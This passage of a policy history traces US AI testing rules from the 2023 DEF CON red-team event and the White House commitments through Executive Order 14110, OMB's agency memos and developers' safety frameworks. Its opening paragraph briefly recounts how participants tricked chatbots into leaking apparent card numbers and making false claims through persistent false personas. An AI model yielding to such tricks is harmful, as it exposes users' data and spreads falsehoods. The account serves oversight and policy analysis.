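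The methods that worked were rarely technical. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that a security consultant asked one model for any 16-digit numbers it held. When it replied that there were too many, he asked for those starting with 4147, and it produced what looked like a list of Visa card numbers. His son got another model to say that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence" by repeatedly claiming to be a historian with a doctorate. An 11-year-old got a model to give directions to a nonexistent volcano.

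The organisers pointed out in their summary that ordinary users use similar tricks by accident. They mention their opinions and personal details while chatting with a model, and may unintentionally lead it to the answer they want. The organisers also found that successful attacks were hard to tell apart from normal, skilful prompting. A filter that blocked every request for role play would stop some attacks, but it would also block legitimate uses such as writing fiction. More reassuringly, when users wrote aggressive messages, the models mostly matched their tone without pushing them further, and in a few cases a model calmed the exchange down.

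Judging was difficult because experts could disagree about whether a particular sentence was a failure. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than members of other professions. Some judges took this as a remark about the usefulness of medicine. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and was also judging, thought the model had ranked people, because who becomes a doctor is not random. This disagreement was more basic than the question the 2022 principle had left open, which was how well a system must perform to pass.

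These results cannot show how often chatbots go wrong in normal use, because participants were trying to cause errors, chose their own challenges and submitted only the conversations they thought had worked. The results also cannot be used to rank the companies, because the data did not identify the vendors and the products were of different kinds. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra filters. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop that the organisers had accepted agreements "more constraining than I'd like" and that it had been hard to get the companies to come at all, which took pressure from the White House.

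The exercise only partly met OSTP's standard of independent evaluation. Most participants neither built the models nor answered to those who did, which was a real improvement on private testing. But the companies decided what to supply, and the public could not tell which company's model had failed. Staff of Cohere and Google, two of the companies whose models were tested, also helped write the organisers' report. The report describes its analysis as independent, and nothing suggests that its writers slanted it, but an auditor under the 2022 principle would not have had ties to those companies.

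For the August 2024 event, the organisers changed the format and had 495 hackers look for flaws in a single open model, OLMo (*To Err is AI*, 2024). A panel that included OLMo's own safety staff paid participants who showed that the model's documentation needed correcting; a single odd reply was no longer enough. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes this second event as less flashy and more focused on procedure, including how people report flaws.

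### The July 2023 commitments

In July 2023, three weeks before the hackers met in Las Vegas, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These commitments directed red-teaming towards different dangers from those addressed in Las Vegas. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

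The companies first promised to red-team their models, both with their own staff and with outsiders such as independent experts in the relevant fields. They would do so for every major public release that the commitments covered. They also promised "significant attention" to five areas:

- whether a model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons;
- whether it helps people to find and exploit weaknesses in software;
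- what it can do when connected to tools and other systems, including physical ones;
- whether it can copy itself;
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination.

Bias and discrimination carry over from the Blueprint, but four of the five areas concern capabilities. The July version of the commitments applied to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so at first it covered no product on the market. The September version applied to models more powerful than the best one the company had already produced. This suited the new signatories better, since several might never build the most capable model in the industry.

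Each company also committed to publishing reports on what its models can do, where they fall short and how it tested them. The White House did not assign anyone to check whether the companies kept any of these commitments.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to do that from outside. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and applied each to 16 companies. Two researchers separately made all 480 scoring decisions, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest. A company earned a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

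The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple came last with 13 per cent. On red-teaming alone, the average was 35 per cent. Seven of the 16 companies earned the point for internal red-teaming, and eight earned the point for external red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the third point, for covering all the areas of risk in the promise. Six companies (Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce) earned no red-teaming points.

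On reporting, all 16 companies had published something about what their models could do, but only five had reported safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. They had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, then a new testing body at NIST, access to their models.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its commitments. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have done the work in private. A point is equally ambiguous, because the scoring does not distinguish between a week of red-teaming and a year of it, and the commitments never said how much was enough. The red-teaming figures add up, but the study mistakenly gives two averages for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 17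 per cent in the summary and 23 per cent in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in one place and full marks in the other.

It is even harder to say whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average and the September group 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. That seems right, since OpenAI and Anthropic were red-teaming their models before they promised to, and companies can easily promise what they already do. The study does show that, after a year or more, outsiders could confirm the central testing promise for fewer than half of the companies.

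### Two tracks in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, turned some of these ideas into instructions. Its opening principles call for evaluations that test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use", and for monitoring of their performance after deployment. This is close to a summary of the 2022 principle, but it appears under safety and security, where the order does not mention the Blueprint. The order mentions the Blueprint three paragraphs later, under equity and civil rights, as one of the steps the administration had already taken against discrimination.

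The order's operative sections follow the same division. Section 10.1, which covers federal agencies' own use of AI, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, to issue guidance within 150 days. The guidance had to set minimum practices for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, including, where appropriate, six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and NIST's framework. Under these six, agencies would consult the public, assess the quality of their data, look for and reduce discrimination, tell people when they used AI, monitor it continuously, and let a human reviewer reconsider harmful decisions.

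This is the clearest case of a policy derived from the Blueprint, because the order states the connection. Three of the six practices (consultation, data quality and monitoring) match expectations under the 2022 principle, and the other three come from elsewhere in the Blueprint. Testing before use is not among the six, but the list was not meant to be complete, and OMB added such testing when it wrote the guidance. Section 10.1 also required OMB to make recommendations on outside testing, including red-teaming of generative AI, and on independent evaluation of vendors' claims about their products. The part of the order that builds on the Blueprint therefore includes red-teaming as a recommendation to agencies that use AI, not as a duty of the companies that develop it.

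Section 4 of Executive Order 14110 deals with companies that develop AI and does not cite the Blueprint. It gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write red-teaming guidelines for developers. NIST also had to start work on ways to evaluate AI capabilities that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Secretary of Energy had to develop tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or other threats. The Secretary of Commerce had to make certain developers report to the government. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence.

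The White House defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often carried out in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", unexpected behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. On paper, the definition therefore covers both the Blueprint's concerns, such as whether a model insults one ethnic group more than another, and national security concerns, such as whether it provides a recipe for nerve gas.

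The reporting rules were narrower. Once NIST had written its guidelines, companies would report their models' results in red-teaming based on them. Until then, they had to report any results concerning four hazards, which follow the July commitments closely:

| Area | July 2023 commitments | Interim reports under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Lower barriers to biological weapons for non-state actors |
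| Computer attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
| Tools | Use of tools, including control of physical systems | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Copying | Self-replication | Self-replication or propagation |
| Society | Bias and discrimination | Not included |

The four hazards appear in the same sequence. The order gives no source for its list, but the most likely one is the set of promises the White House had negotiated three months earlier, or drafts of them. The only item dropped was bias, the one closest to the Blueprint. A company that found its model to be biased had no interim duty to tell the government, even though the order defined red-teaming to include searching for bias.

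Section 4 echoes the 2022 principle once, when it justifies the reporting rules by the need for "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and for critical infrastructure such as power grids. But the 2022 principle is meant to protect the people a system affects, such as patients and benefit claimants, while section 4 is meant to ensure that the country has dependable AI and that its enemies cannot turn it into a weapon.

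### The computing threshold

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful computer attacks; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to block such uses, which is sensible because safeguards may fail or be removed.

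A company cannot apply this definition before training because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The order therefore used the amount of computing as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (basic calculations such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

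A common approximation shows what this means in practice:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model learns from. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model, for a total of about six.

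Take a model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^25

This is 10 per cent below the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report on the model under the interim conditions. The same model would have reached 10^26 if trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters would have needed about 167 trillion. The approximation counts only the parameters used to process each token, so the estimate would be lower for a model that uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time.

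Companies also had to report large computing clusters. The interim condition covered machines in one data centre, joined by a fast network, that could in theory do 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real training runs more slowly, but a company with a reportable cluster could still have trained a reportable model in weeks.

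The threshold was practical because a company could estimate its computing before training a model, and an official could check the figure. But it measured the computing used to train a model, not what the model could do. A developer with better data might have built a more dangerous model with 9 × 10^25 operations than a rival did with 2 × 10^26, and only the rival would have had to report. The Blueprint covered systems according to their effect on people, so even a spreadsheet could be covered. Hospitals' sepsis alerts and employers' hiring filters fell far below the section 4 threshold, whatever harm they did.

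### A duty to report, not to pass

Companies above the threshold had to give the government ongoing reports on their training activities and how they protected them from attack. The reports also had to cover who owned and held the model weights, how the companies guarded them, the results of red-teaming, and the steps the companies had taken to improve those results and make the model safer.

The order did not set a score that a model had to reach or make release depend on test results. Unlike a new medicine, a model did not need official approval before release. A company could have reported that its model gave a novice useful help with a biological weapon, described its safeguards and released the model the next day without breaking any rule in section 4.

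Singh and colleagues write that the order required companies to carry out red-teaming. This overstates the text, at least for the period before NIST's guidelines. The interim rule covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had no results to report, and the order did not require it to run the tests. For the later period, the wording implies that results based on NIST's guidelines will exist, which is closer to a duty to test, but it does not specify whether the tests must come before release.

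Section 4 had a stronger legal basis than the 2022 principle because Biden backed it with a statute, whereas OSTP could only make recommendations. But its testing provisions were weaker than what OSTP had wanted, which was independent evaluators, public results where possible, and a real chance that a bad result would stop deployment. Under section 4, developers could do all the testing themselves, reported the results to the government, and decided whether to release the model. Supporters of the order could fairly reply that reporting was a necessary first step, because in 2023 no official could have said what score a frontier model should need to pass.

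### What was in place by January 2025

NIST completed much of the work the order assigned to it. In July 2024 it published a generative AI companion to its risk framework, and the US AI Safety Institute issued draft guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Wang and colleagues note that the guidance also covers protecting model weights. The guidance was still a draft when Biden left office.

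In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned the order's reporting requirements into a standing regulation. It had not made the rule final by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The revocation removed the legal basis that the order had given for requiring developers to tell the government what their red-teaming found. The companies' 2023 commitments stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues point out, so developers had still promised to red-team their new models.

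## 2022 to 2026: pre-deployment testing of AI used by federal agencies

When OMB carried out section 10.1 of Executive Order 14110 in March 2024, it required federal agencies to test AI systems before using them, whether the agencies had built or bought them. Agencies still had to do this testing after President Trump revoked the order, and OMB kept much of the requirement in new guidance in April 2025.

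### The first year

Before OMB acted, agencies were free to ignore the Blueprint. Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of 15 federal departments to find out whether they had responded to it in its first year. Five departments had named it in a public document: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve, including those five, had done work since October 2022 that fitted at least one of its principles. (The study names only two exceptions, which would make 13.)

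Much of this work had started earlier or had another cause. The health department had published an AI strategy in January 2021 and a handbook on trustworthy AI that September. The Energy Department had released a risk handbook two months before the Blueprint. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but under its plan for complying with Executive Order 13960, the 2020 order on agencies' use of AI. ChatGPT had also been released by then, giving every department a new reason to focus on AI. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's impact on the departments was "limited to non-existent".

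The study's method was likely to miss some influence. Officials who must obey an executive order usually cite it, but those who took advice from a non-binding paper had no reason to say so. The study omitted interviews, a systematic search of officials' speeches, independent agencies, and most of the bureaus within departments. It is good evidence that few departments explicitly acted on the Blueprint, but weaker evidence that nobody used its ideas. It also covers a period before the Blueprint had its clearest route into policy.

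### OMB's minimum practices of March 2024

OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline. The memorandum bound agencies but gave the public no new rights. It set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI where its output was a principal basis for a decision or action. National security systems and the intelligence agencies were exempt. Other agencies had to adopt the practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI.

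An agency first had to complete an impact assessment stating what the system was for, what benefit the agency expected (such as shorter waiting times), how the system might fail and who would be most affected. It also had to examine the quality of the data. OMB advised agencies to train systems to predict an outcome that they could measure reliably and that represented what they wanted to know. Epic's first sepsis model, which was trained on billing codes, probably would not have met that standard. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

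The agency then had to test the system for its real-world setting. OMB wanted testers to follow best practice in the field, listen to the people operating the system, and test under conditions that mirrored actual use "as closely as possible". These expectations and the quoted phrase come from the 2022 principle. An agency that could not see a vendor's code could send the system its own queries and record the answers, or give the vendor test data and ask for the results. OMB warned agencies to make sure vendors had not already trained their systems on that data.

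Agencies then had to conduct what OMB called an independent evaluation, in which someone at the agency who had not been directly involved in development reviewed the assessment and test results and confirmed that the system worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks. This was much weaker than the outside scrutiny OSTP had wanted. An agency's chief AI officer could do the review, although that officer's job also included promoting AI.

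Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, and people had to review and retest it at least once a year and after any significant change. For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to consult affected communities, check whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups, tell people about decisions that went against them, and offer an appeal and, where practicable, a human alternative.

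OMB was stricter with agencies that skipped the tests than with those whose systems did badly. An agency that had not followed the practices by the deadline had to stop using the AI. If the tests failed to show the expected benefits, the agency "should not" use it. The agency also had to stop using the AI if its risks exceeded an acceptable level and could not be reduced, but OMB let the agency decide what was acceptable.

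Agencies could also delay or avoid some of the requirements. OMB could give them up to one more year to comply for a particular use. A chief AI officer could waive a practice for one system after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed. OMB referred agencies to the Blueprint for practices beyond the minimum.

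### The April 2025 replacement

On 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum cites the 2020 executive order and one that Trump signed in January 2025, but not the Blueprint. It merged the two earlier categories into "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights, safety, access to services or other listed interests. Most of the practices survived in some form:

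| Practice | 2022 principle | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Extensive, in conditions as close as possible to deployment | In a real-world context, in conditions as close as possible to deployment | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Comparison | Existing human performance | Alternatives to AI, if the agency cannot quantify the benefit | Existing agency processes |
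| Independent evaluation | Outsiders with access to the system | Agency staff who confirm that the system works | Agency staff who comment on the impact assessment |
| Consultation | Affected communities and experts | Affected communities, for rights-impacting AI | A way for users and the public to send feedback, where appropriate |
| Discrimination | Error rates by group; otherwise left to the second principle | Tests for differences between groups, for rights-impacting AI | No separate test, but the assessment covers unlawful discrimination |
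| Monitoring | For as long as the system is in use | Ongoing, with new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with tests and periodic human review where feasible |
| Ending use | A possible result of testing or monitoring | Required if unacceptable risks remain | Required if proper mitigation is impossible |

The internal reviewer lost the most authority. Under M-25-21, the reviewer reports concerns to the official who signs to accept the risk, and that official may proceed anyway. Agencies also no longer had to seek out consultation and could wait for feedback, though people who do not know that a system is being used to judge them are unlikely to send any.

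The change on discrimination also means that agencies may miss disparities. Suppose a tool that screens job applications wrongly rejects older people twice as often as younger ones. M-24-10 required an agency to look for that difference. M-25-21 requires it to describe any information about protected groups in the data, consider effects on civil rights and monitor for possible violations of the law, but an agency could do all of this without calculating the two error rates. OMB also dropped the requirements to notify people of adverse decisions and to let them opt out.

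However, the new text's comparison requirement is closer to the Blueprint than M-24-10's was. Agencies must now compare the expected benefit with their existing processes in every impact assessment, whereas M-24-10 clearly called for a comparison only when the agency could not quantify the benefit.

OMB made the changes to speed up AI adoption. Vought told agencies to remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks", keep requirements to the minimum needed for trustworthy use, and match the effort to the risk. Agencies were to let trained officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, so that projects would not have to wait for senior approval. This argument has some merit, because delaying a tool does harm if the process it would replace is slow or error-prone, and an agency that must run a full assessment on every minor tool may do all of them badly.

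The same reasoning probably explains a new exemption for pilots. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small and short, the chief AI officer approves it, people can, when possible, choose whether to take part, and the agency still follows the practices where it can. M-24-10 had encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing but did not exempt them.

OMB's guidance on testing also had gaps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in March 2026 that OMB needed to explain how agencies should consider privacy when evaluating and auditing models that contain sensitive information, according to MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says*. OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of the ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified for GAO, according to Collins (2026), *GAO Calls on OMB to Address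 Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to document the practices for every high-impact use or safely discontinue it. When the year ended, the trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes 15 of them and gives no totals, so readers cannot calculate a government-wide compliance rate from it.

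Of the 15, only Labor and Veterans Affairs claimed compliance that their own inventories did not appear to contradict. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. Veterans Affairs filled in nine self-reported compliance fields for each of 90 deployed uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also reported that it had moved four other uses back to an earlier stage or retired them.

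NASA also said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but according to its inventory, the agency was still developing the monitoring and had not completed the independent review. The State Department retired one use and listed no appeal process for the other two. The Environmental Protection Agency had one deployed use that did not yet meet every requirement.

Some agencies instead reclassified AI systems they had labeled high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a system for managing records was not high-impact. The Energy Department did the same with both of its deployed high-impact uses, two of Microsoft's Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Energy Department's decision may well have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails does not obviously decide anything. It also shows that a rule about specific uses is hard to apply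 to a general-purpose product.

The General Services Administration did not sort its AI uses by risk. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses. The Departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security (DHS), Justice and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. DHS had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the date for a year and had been preparing for similar rules since March 2024.

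Across the whole government, agencies reported 2,133 uses of AI in 2024, according to FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, they reported about 3,600 in the 2025 inventory, of which 12 per cent were high-impact, down from roughly 16 per cent under the old categories. By those percentages, the number of uses under the stricter rules rose from about 340 to about 430.

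NASA accounts for part of the fall. Its reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects. Excluding NASA, the high-impact share in 2025 would be nearly 14 per cent. The rest of the fall could reflect the new definition, more cautious labelling in 2024, or a real shift towards routine office tools.

DHS published its update in July 2026, three months late. The department had more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, some in immigration enforcement. One was Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph someone and search for a match in government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

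Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the app sends images to systems managed by Customs and Border Protection, and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) says it does not own or operate the models. ICE must still follow the testing rules, which apply to the agency using the AI. Its use of another agency's systems makes a separate test more important, because a phone photo taken in the street may be harder to match than one taken at an airport desk.

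Reviewers disagreed about how much DHS had disclosed. In February 2026, GAO found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, but the records gave little detail about how well enforcement tools performed (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, 2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards.

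### Deciding what counts as high-impact

Agencies decide which uses the rules cover. OMB presumes some uses to be high-impact, such as fraud detection in government services and screening of job applicants, but an agency can decide that a use is not high-impact because the AI is not a principal basis for its decisions. The 2025 inventory includes 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies gave this reason and that she found the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who had helped to announce the Blueprint, said it would be much easier to judge whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all. OSTP had used roughly that test in 2022, when it included systems that aid decisions.

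The Trump administration kept the principal-basis test from M-24-10 but made exemptions easier to grant. Under the 2024 memo, only the chief AI officer could exempt a presumed use, and only after a documented risk assessment of that system. Under M-25-21, another appropriate official can grant the exemption and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gave the fullest defence of a narrow reading of "high-impact" AI. It told agencies that most AI used to evaluate applicants is not high-impact (Alder 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result has supplied a separate justification for the decision. Its chief information officer said agencies had been "overly cautious" in applying the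 strict rules to any use of AI in hiring.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. He told Alder that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them is likely to influence who gets the job, yet the agency would not have to test it. His objection is persuasive because OPM's argument depends on how officials behave when short of time. The tool saves them little work if they study every application as thoroughly as they would without it, and their review is less independent if they rely on its summaries to go faster. Testing officials and the tool together would show which they do, but an agency that follows OPM's advice need not run that test.

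The Small Business Administration shows how self-classification can fail. It was one of the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses by April 2026. In September its inspector general reported that it had no process for identifying them (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general also found that the agency's inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot's model could flag loans as fraudulent. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, but the inspector general thought it met OMB's definition.

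The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a process for identifying high-impact uses. In the same month, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) covered a report that found the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

### Waivers

Agencies have made little use of waivers. Under M-25-21 the grounds for a waiver are the same as in 2024, and the chief AI officer must confirm each one every year. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories. The Energy Department had waived independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it had classed the tool as not high-impact, which already exempted it from the minimum practices. Reclassifying a tool as not high-impact is simpler for an agency than waiving a practice, because it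 removes all the minimum practices at once and no one has to claim that testing would obstruct critical work.

DHS has since given itself a broader power. Its chief AI officer can now waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance, under a directive that took effect in September 2026 (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an end date.

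Waivers under the directive must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of the minimum practices. Those conditions protect DHS's own bans less. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told Wilkinson that any competent officer could write a justification that explained away a conflict with other policies.

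### One use from start to finish: a licence-plate reader

DHS says ICE's License Plate Capture and Analysis tool became operational in September 2025. DHS classed the tool as high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes tracking private vehicles over time in public places for law enforcement.

The next step under M-25-21 is a test before use. OMB does not say how to test a plate reader, but ICE could photograph several thousand plates with known numbers, by day and night and at different speeds, and count the reader's mistakes. If the vendor kept its software secret, ICE could still submit the photographs and check the answers. A reader with 99 per cent accuracy would misread 100 of every 10,000 plates. OMB sets no passing score, and the acceptable error rate depends on what officers do with a reading.

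ICE would then complete the impact assessment. It would compare the tool with its existing process, which might be officers entering plate numbers by hand, and consider the privacy of drivers it has no reason to investigate. Someone else at the agency would comment on the assessment, and a named official would sign to accept the risk. After that, ICE would need to train officers, perhaps to check each plate by eye before stopping a car. It would also have to monitor errors, set up a fail-safe where practicable, and give people a way to send feedback and, when appropriate, appeal.

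All of this had to be in place by 3 April 2026 unless ICE obtained a waiver or stopped using the tool. Every safeguard field for the tool read "in-progress" in the earlier inventory, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. In July DHS moved the tool back to the pilot stage without giving a reason and removed the information about its safeguards.

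The pilot exemption may apply, but only if the programme is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. Drivers on a public road can hardly choose whether to take part, although OMB requires that choice only "when possible". Even in a pilot, ICE should follow the minimum practices where practicable, which would include counting misread plates. After the programme had run for about ten months, the public inventory still did not show whether anyone had counted them.

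## 2023 to 2026: testing and release decisions under developers' safety frameworks

Federal agencies test AI under OMB's rules, but the companies that build frontier models mostly test under their own, which they publish as developer safety frameworks. In a framework, a company explains how evaluation results will determine a model's safeguards and whether the company trains the model further or releases it. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised theirs. In 2026, OpenAI released a model that had reached the highest danger level in its framework.

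### The steps from hazard to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first edition of its framework, is a good guide to the steps because it defines each level of risk in detail. OpenAI began by naming four hazards: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models that act on their own. It considered only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Any harm from Epic's first sepsis model, which missed two-thirds of cases, would fall far below that threshold.

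Developers next set capability thresholds. OpenAI rated each hazard low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, the rating was low if a model was no more useful than a textbook or a search engine, and medium if it gave experts meaningful extra help with a known threat. The rating was high if, for instance, someone with only an introductory university course could create such a threat with the model's help, and critical if anyone could.

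Evaluators then test the model twice. In the first round, they try to elicit its most harmful behavior, using carefully written prompts and versions of the model trained further for the misuse in question. The results indicate what someone who stole the model or got past its safeguards could do with it. In the second round, they run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place.

Suppose a model scores high for weapons in the first round. OpenAI would protect the model weights against theft at the level required for that score. It would also add filters or train the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the safeguarded model scored medium, OpenAI could release it. If it still scored high, OpenAI could continue developing it but not release it. If it scored critical, OpenAI would have to stop development as well. After a release, the company watches for misuse and updates the score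 if necessary.

These steps follow much the same order as those OSTP set out in 2022, but they leave out OSTP's comparison with human performance. A model could therefore pass all of them and still be useless to customers.

### Where the frameworks came from

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered only large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft, which it called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's most notable commitment as a promise to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its ability to scale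 exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy the policy. Anthropic (2026) claims some success, saying that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Google DeepMind took eight months. Its Frontier Safety Framework uses thresholds called critical capability levels. A September 2025 revision expanded the framework's safety reviews to cover some large-scale uses of models inside the company as well as external launches.

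Also in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They promised to publish frameworks of this kind, to assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In a progress note for the next summit, OpenAI (2025) presented its Preparedness Framework as part of its work on commitments made at earlier summits.

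The frameworks do not appear to be based on the Blueprint. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes a history of every change since 2023 and never mentions the Blueprint. In the introduction to its 2023 framework, OpenAI credits other organisations' responsible scaling policies and the July 2023 commitments to the White House. Google DeepMind's framework and the Seoul commitments contain no known reference to the Blueprint. The July 2023 commitments could link the Blueprint to the frameworks indirectly, but the companies did not add the commitments' item on bias to the hazards they track.

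### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first substantial revision of its safety framework, in October 2024, required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. It also called for full assessments every six months rather than every three, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing if that came first. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

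The promise to pause remained in place after these changes. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That month, Anthropic also activated its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content.

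Anthropic withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reported that the company confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause scaling or delay deployment when its safety measures failed to keep up with its models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

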